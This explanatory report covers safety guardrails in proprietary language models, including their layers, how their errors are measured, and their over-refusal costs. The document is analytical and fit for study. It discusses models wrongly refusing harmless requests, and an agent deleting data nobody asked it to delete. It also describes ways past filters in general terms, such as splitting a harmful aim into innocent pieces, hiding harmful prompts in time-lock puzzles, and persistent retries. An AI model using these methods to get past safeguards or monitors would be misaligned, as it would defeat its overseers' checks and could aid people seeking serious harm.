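# Safety guardrails in proprietary language models: what they prevent, what they miss and what they cost

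## What safety guardrails are and how their errors are measured

Safety guardrails, or safeguards, are the measures a company uses to keep a language model from producing certain outputs or behaving in certain ways. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to what people type. Some guardrails are behaviour the model learned in training, while others are written instructions, separate filters and rules about who may hold an account. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have both kinds. These models are proprietary, meaning that the company keeps the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds) to itself, and everyone else uses the model through the company's service.

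A guardrail can err by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one. A company that works to reduce one error often increases the other.

### The path of one request

Suppose a pharmacology student uploads a research paper on snake venom and asks why one component makes blood pressure collapse. Scientists developed the hypertension drug captopril from such components, as Anthropic notes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). But the question is also about how a poison works, so it is a dual-use request, meaning that the answer could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose.

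The provider's service combines the student's message with a system prompt, which holds the provider's standing instructions for the model. If the student is using an app that another company (the developer) has built on the model, the developer's instructions are added too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, the company trains its models to rank the system prompt above the developer's instructions, and those above the user's. Written instructions are quick to change but fairly weak. When a 2025 update made the older model GPT-4o prone to flattering its users, OpenAI withdrew the update and edited the system prompt. For GPT-5, it addressed the problem through training, which has more effect on what a model writes.

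A safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system, also checks the message. It flags requests and answers that break a rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two stages of checking for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. A fast classifier determines only whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines where the response falls in OpenAI's list of threats, and blocks it if the risk is high. The venom question would very likely reach the second stage on its topic alone. With some systems, the student might trigger a classifier without mentioning venom. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* states that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory.

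Training limits what the model itself will answer. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, and to answer dual-use questions with general explanations that leave out actionable detail, which OpenAI calls safe completions. A refusal is any response that declines all or part of a request. When biosafety specialists wrote hard prompts to get past these limits, training alone kept 92.1% of the answers from GPT-5's thinking version within the rules. OpenAI says the surrounding layers must catch the other 7.9%. Those layers check both the question and the answer. In higher-risk uses of Astra, some classifiers monitor patterns in the model's internal activity and pause the text on the screen while another check determines whether it may continue.

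A service with a fallback passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic, for example, sends toxicology questions from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5. OpenAI has routed suspicious cybersecurity traffic from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. The second model has its own guardrails, so it may block the request too. Anthropic blocks any attempt to extract a Fable model's reasoning, with no fallback.

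The slowest layer works at the level of the account. OpenAI warns developers that if an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, it will return an error and send an email. If such requests continue, usually for seven days, it will cut off the organisation's access. It can also block a single end user of an app, using an identifier that the developer attaches to each request, but it currently cannot reverse such a block. Anthropic keeps all traffic with its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

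A provider can also loosen the guardrails for an account after checking who the user is and what the work is for, an arrangement called trusted access. In one test, OpenAI had Astra produce working demonstrations of software flaws, which defenders use to decide what to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard access and 92% with trusted access.

### Who can change a layer, and who can see it

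A provider can control the outer layers only if it keeps the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters, whereas every request to a proprietary model passes through a service that the provider controls, so the provider can add a layer after release. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier for Claude Fable 5, then three weeks old, because Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. In August the company retrained its biology classifier and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Because of such changes, two groups that test the same model two months apart may well be testing different guardrails.

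Users see little of how guardrails work. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that Fable 5's reply to a developer's request is labelled "refusal" both when a classifier blocks the request and when the model itself declines. Another field may name the classifier, but it can be empty. If a fallback model takes over before any text of a streamed answer has appeared, the stream doesn't show the switch, and the developer has to look for it in the usage record at the end. At OpenAI, a user whose request fails an extra check sees "This content can't be shown". Google's *Safety and content filters* lists reasons for rejecting a prompt, including one that means only that the reason is unspecified. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, developers can adjust some of Gemini's filters, but other protections are always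 on. Someone using an app built on Gemini may therefore be unable to tell whether Google or the app's maker set a given restriction.

Outside researchers have to infer which layer produced a refusal from the pattern of refusals. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models and found that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models fell into a single category, references to safety policy. On a smaller set of prompts, rewording the system prompt changed those models' refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for other companies' models. The researchers concluded that the refusals probably came from something that acts before a prompt reaches the model, not from the model's weights. That is plausible, but a model can also learn a stock refusal in training, and outsiders cannot check which explanation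 is correct.

### Three aims under one word

Most measurements of guardrails concern misuse, such as a user seeking help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Guardrails also include measures that protect the user. For example, OpenAI sets stricter limits on topics such as eating disorders and emotional reliance for people it believes to be under 18, and it tests whether Astra can recognise a risk of self-harm that becomes apparent only across several messages.

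Other guardrails aim to shape the model's own conduct. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats unauthorised actions by the model as a separate route to harm that doesn't require a malicious user. While Astra works on a task, a monitor reads its reasoning and actions, and can pause or end the task if, for example, the model starts deleting data that nobody asked it to delete. Because the monitor runs alongside the work, some damage may occur before it intervenes.

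These aims need different measures of success. Blocking more of the harmful requests may count as success against misuse, but a flat refusal may leave a person who writes about suicide worse off. When an agent exceeds its instructions, there may have been no harmful request to refuse.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless request that a guardrail blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Deciding which blocks count as mistakes is difficult because providers deliberately block some probably harmless requests to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin. In its June post on Fable 5, Anthropic described such blocks as false positives, but in later documentation for Fable 5.1, it defined false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Read literally, that excludes the safety margin. A company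 using this definition could widen the margin and block more harmless requests, such as those from pharmacology students, without reporting more false positives. Counting every blocked harmless request as a false positive avoids this problem.

The refusal rate, the share of requests that a system refuses, also depends on what counts as a refusal. For the same set of answers, Weidener and colleagues got 30.2% when they counted those that declined or sidestepped the task, and 47.3% when they also counted partial, hedged answers and those with no usable content.

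An input that gets past a guardrail is a jailbreak, and the attack success rate is nominally the share of attacks that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that researchers actually report the share of harmful goals that an attacker reached, which grows with the number of tries. If a single try works with probability p, then at least one of K independent tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 1% and 392 tries, the number used in one published comparison, this probability is 98%. The reported rate also depends on the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks succeed exactly half of the time on each of two systems, and a judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts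 successes on one system and undercounts them on the other.

None of these rates covers both kinds of error. Youden's J, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for medical tests, does. It is the share of harmful requests blocked minus the share of harmless requests blocked. A perfect guardrail scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. Take two imaginary models that each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

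| | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Refusal rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 75% | 0.30 |
| Model B | 80 | 5 | 42.5% | 0.75 |

Of A's 150 blocks, 60 fall on harmless requests, so its higher refusal rate alone does not show that it is the better guardrail. J has a weakness too, because it gives the two errors equal weight. B lets through 20 harmful requests and A lets through 10. If any one of them could contribute to an epidemic, a provider might reasonably prefer A. J also does not account for how rare harmful requests are. If one request in a thousand is harmful, B would block 80 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones out of every 100,000 it received.

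The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 66.2% and 99%. This gives a J of 0.78 for Astra and 0.65 for Sol. Astra separates the two kinds of request better by this measure, but it also blocks nearly five times as many benign requests.

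Companies often publish recall and precision instead. Recall, the first half of J, is the share of harmful cases that a classifier catches. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. GPT-5's second-stage biology monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on a deliberately hard test set, so about one flag in three was wrong. OpenAI had tuned it to catch as much as possible and accepted that it would sometimes stop safe uses. Test results also depend on which layers are on. OpenAI runs many of its published safety tests on Astra without the filters it has in production, so those scores describe the trained model, not the whole system that people use.

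### Requests, sessions and users

The formula for repeated attacks also applies to wrongful blocks. Suppose a classifier blocks each harmless request independently with a probability of 1%. A user who sends 50 harmless requests in a session has about a 40% chance of at least one wrongful block, and after 500 requests the chance is over 99%. The same guardrail can therefore have an error rate of 1%, 40% or 99%, depending on whether errors are measured per request, per session or per user.

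At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If each session held 20 requests, 5% of sessions would correspond to roughly 0.26% of requests, and the share would be lower if sessions were longer. The 5% figure also includes correct blocks, so it cannot be compared directly with a false positive rate from a test set.

Even this conversion is rough, because blocks fall mostly on certain users and conversations, which an average over all users doesn't show. A toxicologist may be blocked every day and a novelist never. One block also makes the next more likely, since the flagged text stays in the conversation and can set off the classifier again. OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on every request from an account that has recently sent many risky ones, including requests that have nothing to do with biology or cybersecurity.

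### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Theorists can ask whether any guardrail could stop every harmful answer without also stopping harmless ones. In training experiments, researchers alter a model and compare it with an unaltered copy, which can show what caused a change in behaviour. Researchers use test sets to measure false positive rates under fixed conditions, on prompts written or chosen for the purpose. Red-teaming, in which experts attack a system with permission, measures the time and skill it takes to get past a guardrail, but not how often people with bad intentions try.

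Researchers need human participants to find out whether a guardrail reduces what people can do, or how people react to a refusal. Before-and-after tests can distinguish behaviour that a guardrail removed from behaviour that it only made harder to see. Companies' own records can show how often misuse and wrongful blocks happen in practice, but the companies choose what to publish. A full case study of one system, such as Claude Fable 5 between June and November 2026, can show how a provider under pressure accepts more of one error to reduce the other, though other providers might not do the same.

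## Theory: why limits on harmful answers also block harmless ones

A pharmacology student who asks why snake venom makes blood pressure collapse may use exactly the same words as a poisoner. A provider that sees only the words can at best estimate p, the probability that the request is harmful, and must then risk either blocking a harmless request or answering a harmful one. Decision theory gives the value of p above which blocking has a lower expected loss than answering.

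### The blocking threshold

Let C_fp be the cost of a false positive and C_fn the cost of a false negative. If the provider blocks the request, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. If it answers, the expected cost is p × C_fn. Blocking costs less when p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp, which rearranges to:

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a missed harm and a wrongful block are equally bad, the provider should block only requests that are more likely to be harmful than not. If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Suppose that one in every 500 people who ask the venom question wants to poison someone, which is surely too high. Then p is 0.2%, and the provider should block the question even though the other 499 people are harmless. For almost any request that gives real grounds for doubt, p exceeds 0.1%, so a provider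 that weighs the two errors this way blocks nearly every ambiguous request.

The right threshold depends on the cost ratio, which nobody can measure well. C_fn should include only the harm that an answer adds to what the person could have done without it. If a textbook contains the same explanation, C_fn is small even if the topic is alarming. The provider also bears only part of the loss from either kind of error. Users lose most of the value of a blocked answer, and the public would suffer most of the damage from an epidemic, so a company that counts only its own losses could set the threshold too low or too high.

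When a blocked question falls back to a weaker model, a harmless user loses less than if they got no answer. If the loss is a fifth as large and C_fn stays the same, the threshold in the example falls from 0.1% to 0.02%. But the attacker gets the weaker model's answer too, so C_fn shrinks to the extra harm that the stronger model would have enabled. A fallback therefore justifies wider blocking only if the switch removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It judged that misuse could be catastrophic, that the fallback model would help an attacker less, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

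The same trade-off arises when nobody is attacking the model. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) describes a program that predicts which of a clinical language model's answers users will reject. The researchers chose a strict setting for withholding answers, which produced only three false positives in the test set. For attaching a warning, they accepted many more false positives in order to catch 94–99% of the answers that users rejected, because an unnecessary warning does users little harm.

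In these terms, the safety margin is the band of requests whose p is above the threshold but still low, say between 0.1% and 10%. The cost ratio is only part of the reason for it, because the formula takes p as given, while attackers try to make harmful requests look innocent. If a disguise makes a request with a p of 50% look like one with a p of 5%, a provider that blocks above 10% would let it through, but one that blocks above 0.1% would still stop it. Anthropic gives this as a second reason for its margin, because a minor jailbreak may get answers to the probably harmless requests in the band without getting answers to the harmful ones beyond it.

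### Why most flags are wrong

Harmful requests are rare, and their rarity limits how often a flag can be right. Consider a hypothetical service that receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier that detects 95% of those. The result depends heavily on how often the classifier flags the other 999,900:

| False positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
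|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 95 | about 4,000 | about 2% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | about 16% |

Even the better classifier's flags are wrong about five times out of six, but that alone doesn't make it a bad guardrail. If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the 95 correct flags in the first row prevent as much harm as 95,000 wrongful blocks would cause, and the classifier makes only 4,000. It would do more harm than good if the ratio fell below about 42 to 1. The classifier in the second row would still be worth running at 6 to 1.

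The example also shows how little evidence it takes to reach a low threshold. Before the classifier reads anything, the chance that a request is harmful is 1 in 10,000. A feature that is ten times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones raises that chance to about 1 in 1,000. The name of a toxin could easily be such a feature. This is one reason a guardrail can seem to react to vocabulary even when its designers have trained it to judge intent.

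A flag that justifies blocking one answer may not justify anything more severe. Losing an account hurts a harmless user far more than losing one answer, so the formula requires a much higher p for closing an account. At a 0.4% false positive rate, a provider that closed an account after every flag would be wrong about 42 times out of 43. It therefore makes sense that OpenAI waits for repeated high-risk requests before it cuts off an organisation.

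If a guardrail wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests and its errors are independent, about 4.9% of sessions with 50 harmless requests will contain a wrongful block. Errors are often not independent, though. A million harmless requests make up 20,000 such sessions and produce 1,000 wrongful blocks. Independent errors would interrupt about 975 of those sessions. If the blocks came in runs of ten within a session, they would interrupt only about 100 sessions, or 0.5%, but each of those users would be blocked ten times.

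The errors of separate safeguard layers are also not independent. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards on 100 harmless prompts, counting any prompt that got no answer as a false refusal. Two simple text filters each had a rate of 8%, but neither had blocked anything. The underlying model had refused those prompts by itself, so stacking the two filters should leave the rate at about 8%, rather than the 15% or so expected if their errors were independent. Adding up the error rates of separate layers can therefore overstate the whole system's false refusal rate.

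### Moving the threshold and improving the classifier

A provider that receives too many complaints can raise the threshold in minutes, which blocks fewer harmless requests but misses more harmful ones. The second classifier in the table produces fewer false positives and still catches 95 harmful requests, which requires a better classifier rather than a different threshold.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the first classifier gives each request a score, and that the scores of harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves of equal width. Raising the threshold until the false positive rate falls from 0.4% to 0.05% would reduce detection from 95% to about 84%. The provider would block 3,500 fewer harmless requests but let through 11 more harmful ones. If letting through one harmful request is as bad as blocking 1,000 harmless ones, the change does more harm than good. To block fewer harmless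 requests without missing more harmful ones, the provider has to move the curves further apart, with better training data, a larger classifier or more information about each request.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) shows how to test for such an improvement. It compares a filter that reads only the request with a system that also reviews the answer in doubtful cases. The researchers tuned both to refuse 4.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. The request filter let the model answer 14.5% of the unsafe prompts, and the combined system 12.5%. The combined system needed an extra review for 3.0% of all requests. Because both refused the same share of safe prompts, the lower figure reflects a better system rather than a stricter setting. The gain is modest and might shrink on new prompts, because the researchers chose the thresholds on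 the same prompts they used to measure it.

Published figures rarely allow such a comparison. When Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026, it rewrote the rules the classifier learns from to describe harmless uses in detail, which should improve the classifier. It also checked that the new version would "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no rate of missed requests, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% fall in fallbacks came from better discrimination and how much from a narrower margin.

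If a student and a poisoner type the same sentence, a classifier that reads only that sentence must treat them alike. More training can make its estimate of p more accurate but cannot give the two people different values of p.

### Harmful aims in harmless parts

Attackers can exploit this ceiling. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that a person can divide a harmful aim into permissible parts, request them in separate conversations and assemble the results, so the filter classifies each part correctly but doesn't prevent the harm.

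A harmful project might need five pieces of information, each of which thousands of people want for ordinary reasons. The value of p might be 50% for the project as a whole but 0.01% for any one piece, which is well below the threshold. To be sure of stopping the project, a provider must block at least one piece for everybody who asks for it. The limit on harmful answers then has to block harmless ones too, even with a more accurate classifier.

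The argument assumes that the attacker already knows which innocent requests will produce the parts and how the parts fit together. Glukhov and colleagues concede that this may often be false. In the extreme case, a model that supplies only single letters can help someone write any forbidden text, but only if that person already has the text. Splitting a request therefore helps people who have a good plan but lack labour or details more than it helps a novice who needs the plan. The researchers add that a model might sometimes supply the plan as well.

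It also assumes that the filter has access to only one conversation at a time. A provider that keeps records and looks for patterns across an account's conversations can recover some of the missing context, but it can't see what the same person asks under another name or on a competitor's service.

One complete solution is for the provider to permit only questions and answers that it has approved in advance, after checking every combination of them. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the model would then work like a large lookup table, and that checking the combinations could take an unreasonable amount of work.

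They also apply Rice's theorem, a classical result in computability, to models that write software. The theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour falls within a permitted set, so no filter can be right about every program a model might write. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory. It also gives no estimate of how often a filter would err on the programs people request, which is what a provider most needs to know.

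### Filters that are weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start from the fact that a filter normally takes much less computing power to run than the model it protects. They argue that if the filter were as powerful as the model, the provider might as well use the filter instead, and would still have to make it safe.

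Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a kind of encryption that Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996. The sender can lock a message quickly, but anyone else needs a long computation to open it. In the 1996 design, the solver repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't speed it up. The sender can take a shortcut because they know the two primes.

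Ball and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Each harmful prompt contains a hidden puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. The filter's Youden's J on these prompts is therefore practically zero, meaning that it blocks almost the same share of harmless prompts as harmful ones. The result also applies to a two-stage service if its fast first stage decides which prompts reach the slower check.

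The proof depends on three conditions besides the mathematics of the puzzle: the filter is substantially weaker than the model, it works without access to the model's internals, and the model solves such puzzles and acts on what it finds. Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but answer that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016, a seemingly artificial flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain allowed a theft of more than $60 million. That is a reason for caution, though they chose the example because the flaw turned out to matter. The theorem establishes that some models defeat every filter substantially weaker than they are, but it leaves open whether Claude or GPT is one of them.

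Further theorems cover stronger filters. If the model and the attacker share a secret, a prompt can get past any filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The proof relies only on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Another version uses public-key encryption instead of a shared secret, but the model must still cooperate with the attacker.

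Checking answers as well as questions doesn't remove the problem in general. Ball and colleagues also prove that a model can produce harmful answers that look harmless even to a filter with more computing power than the model. This result applies only when harm is hard to recognise. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which restates the theorem, notes that a filter is otherwise trivial to construct. The theorem is therefore more worrying for subtle harms than for explicit weapons instructions. An expert can usually recognise instructions for making a nerve agent, but a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers, Ball and colleagues' example, is much harder to judge.

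Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from inside the model. This is an argument against relying on external filters alone, but most large providers also train their models to refuse. The theorem covers only filters without access to the model's internal activity, so it doesn't apply to the OpenAI classifiers that monitor this activity in Astra, though that doesn't guarantee that they work.

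### Do the mathematical results of 2026 change this?

Unlike the splitting argument and Rice's theorem, the theorems of Ball and colleagues rest on unproven mathematics. In 2026, AI systems overturned some long-standing assumptions about hard problems. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true.

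None of Ball and colleagues' theorems assumes this hypothesis. Fortnow and Gasarch explain in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm solves 3-SAT and its close relatives faster but doesn't help with several other famous hard problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. By contrast, a proof that P = NP would mean that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, and both one-way functions and time-lock puzzles would fail. In November, P versus NP was still open, as Fortnow and Gasarch noted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

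News about RSA encryption is more relevant to the main proof, because RSA uses the same kind of number n, and anyone who can factor n can use the sender's shortcut. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents found cheaper attacks on RSA with 1024-bit numbers. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, numbers of 2048 bits or more remained secure, so a longer n would make the puzzle secure again.

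On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reported that two days later the public still didn't know which algorithms were involved. If factoring became easy, the RSA version of the proof would fail. Ball and colleagues point to alternative puzzles based on lattices, a different family of mathematical problems, and Anthropic published new research on lattice cryptography on 30 November. The proof's assumption still stands on the public evidence, but it looks less safe than it did when they published in 2025. If the assumption turned out to be false, we would no longer have a proof that some filters must fail, but we still wouldn't know whether any filter succeeds.

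### Raising the attacker's costs

These arguments rule out perfect filters, which few providers claim to have. Anthropic calls a fully robust model "probably impossible" and aims to make successful jailbreaks difficult. Glukhov and colleagues reach a similar position from theory and recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, where practitioners routinely use tools such as access controls and user monitoring to manage risks they can't eliminate.

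An imperfect barrier can be enough. Suppose a hypothetical attacker makes attempts that each take an hour and have a 0.5% chance of success, so a success takes 200 hours on average. If a check on accounts also has a 5% chance of closing the attacker's account at each attempt, the chance of succeeding before the account closes is 0.5 / 5.5, or about 9%. The two layers together stop about ten accounts out of eleven, although neither is close to perfect.

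The calculation assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. Real attackers learn, open new accounts and share what works, so the second person to use a published jailbreak may need almost no effort. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks therefore takes into account how much effort a technique requires and how easily others could obtain it. The attacker's resources matter too. Two hundred hours of work would deter most people who act on impulse, but would be trivial for a state weapons programme.

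Persistence also shifts the burden towards harmless users. If a filter blocks nine out of ten attempts at a certain kind of question, regardless of who asks, an attacker who makes 22 independent attempts has a 90% chance of getting through at least once, while a student who asks once and gives up has a 10% chance. Trusted access can reduce this unfairness, because a verified identity and purpose lower p for that user without lowering it for everyone else who types the same words. A toxicologist at a known laboratory can probably get such access, but the student may have no employer to confirm what the question is for.

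## Training experiments: refusal, partial answers and removed knowledge

If a pharmacology student and a poisoner type the same question, a model that can only answer or refuse will respond wrongly to one of them. Developers have tried to reduce this problem in training, either by teaching the model to give both people a partial answer or by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model so that it has less to withhold. In the best-controlled experiments, they train two versions of a model that differ in one respect. Comparing the two can show the effects of that difference, including unintended effects on other abilities.

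### The firework question

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) uses a question about fireworks to show how this fails. The user wants to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away and asks about the battery, current, wiring and chance of a misfire. People who put on firework displays need this information, and nothing in the wording suggests malice. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which was trained to comply or refuse, answered in full. When the researchers asked for the same information more bluntly, o3 treated the request as one about explosives and refused.

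At least one of these responses was a mistake. If the figures are dangerous, o3 should not have given them the first time, and if they are harmless, it had no reason to refuse the second time.

GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to give safe completions, declined to give any figures, even for the first version. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist for the supplier or a circuit calculation with symbols in place of numbers. A professional with the data sheet could finish the job from there, but a harmless user got less help from GPT-5 than from o3.

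The threshold formula shows when a partial answer is the best option. Suppose that it gives a harmless user half the value of a full answer and a harmful user a tenth of the help. At the earlier ratio of 1,000 to 1, a provider that can only answer fully or refuse should refuse when p exceeds about 0.1%. A provider that can also answer partially should answer fully below about 0.06%, refuse above about 0.5%, and answer partially in between. Harmless users gain from this option when p is between 0.1% and 0.5%, because they get a partial answer instead of a refusal. They lose when p is between 0.06% and 0.1%, because they would otherwise get a full answer. One user who loses is the person with the firework question, which o3 had answered in full.

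### How OpenAI trains for partial answers

The method extends deliberative alignment, which OpenAI had used to teach o3 to reason about written safety rules. In the supervised stage, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt together with the rules for the prompt's category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and records the reasoning and the answer. A second model, which also has the rules, filters out examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the new model to reproduce the recorded reasoning and answers, so that it learns to apply the rules from memory. The examples for o3 taught it to choose between complying and refusing. Those for GPT-5 add the safe completion as a third choice and teach the model to follow a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives.

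Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. One program scores each answer's safety, s, from 0 to 1, with lower scores for worse violations. Another scores its helpfulness, h, on the same scale. An answer can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering good alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The reward is the product:

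r = h × s

With invented scores, the firework question might come out like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the figures | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and offers of further help | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Multiplying the scores gives no reward to an answer with a safety score of zero, however helpful it is. If OpenAI averaged them instead, such an answer could earn half of the maximum reward. Even with multiplication, the model can earn more reward by being slightly less safe and much more helpful. For example, a full answer with a mild violation (s = 0.8) would earn 0.8, more than the general guidance would.

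### Safer answers and milder mistakes

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each prompt. In the controlled pair, both models resembled OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5's thinking version, which differ in many other ways, so that comparison is more realistic but is weaker evidence that safety training caused any difference in the results.

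In the controlled pair, safe completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit acts. The researchers say these extra failures were probably less severe, as one would expect from a reward that tolerates mild violations, but they didn't test this explanation. The safety gains from o3 to GPT-5 were larger, at 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

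The remaining unsafe answers also became less harmful, which is probably the most valuable side effect of the new training. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The controlled pair showed the same shift on the larger set of prompts. A model trained to leave out operational detail seems to leave some of it out even when it misjudges the request.

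On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, the controlled model gained more than a point on malicious prompts but only a little on benign and dual-use ones. A bare refusal scores 1, and one that adds some safety advice scores 2, so much of the large gain may reflect politer and more informative refusals to people who should not get help anyway. The researchers also averaged helpfulness only over safe answers, so the measure can miss a loss to harmless users. For example, if a grader marked o3's full reply about the fireworks as unsafe, its usefulness to a display organiser would not be counted.

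### When the company writes the rules and grades the results

OpenAI wrote the safety rules, based the reward on them and had AI graders apply them to the answers. A model trained to satisfy a set of rules should do well on a test of those rules, whether or not they are sensible. If OpenAI's policy on pyrotechnics is too strict, GPT-5 looks safer than o3 because it follows the policy, even though o3 was answering a reasonable question.

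OpenAI changed its rules along with the training. It had forbidden anything that closely resembled instructions for wrongdoing. It now forbids answers that would make harm materially easier, so a model may describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms. Some answers that broke the old rules therefore count as safe under the new ones, which suit a model that gives partial answers.

The paper contains two partial checks on this, since neither the AI model that graded severity nor the human reviewers had OpenAI's policy. Three to five reviewers judged the answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, the reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. For GPT-5 and o3, the figures were 90% and 85%. Clearly unsafe answers fell by a third in the first pair and by half in the second. The reviewers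 also compared the helpfulness of all answers, including unsafe ones, and more often chose the safe-completion model, which eases the worry about the AI graders' averages.

The safety improvement therefore doesn't depend only on OpenAI's own definition of safety, though a gain of three points is modest. OpenAI still chose the prompts and recruited the reviewers. The reviewers had a good record on office-type tasks, but few people with that background could tell whether a paragraph about virology would help someone make a weapon.

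OpenAI used the same kind of AI grading in the safety document for GPT-5. GPT-5's fast version did better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on requests for illicit advice, which OpenAI attributes to safe completions, but it did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's staff read the sexual exploitation answers and judged the violations to be of low severity, so the company was again assessing its own model. SecureBio's later test of GPT-6 Astra is more independent, but it covered the whole system, including filters, so it can't show how much the training contributed.

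### The cost to reasoning

The OpenAI experiments compare two kinds of safety training, but researchers need a model without safety training to learn how much that training weakens other abilities.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with three openly available reasoning models, all built on the same base model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They trained each model on 1,000 safety examples, going through the set five times, and then tested it on difficult questions and on 1,000 new harmful prompts. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, pairs a short, fixed piece of reasoning with an immediate refusal. The other, SafeChain, contains long reasoning about why and how to respond safely. Results for the main model, s1.1-32B, were as follows:

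| Version | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

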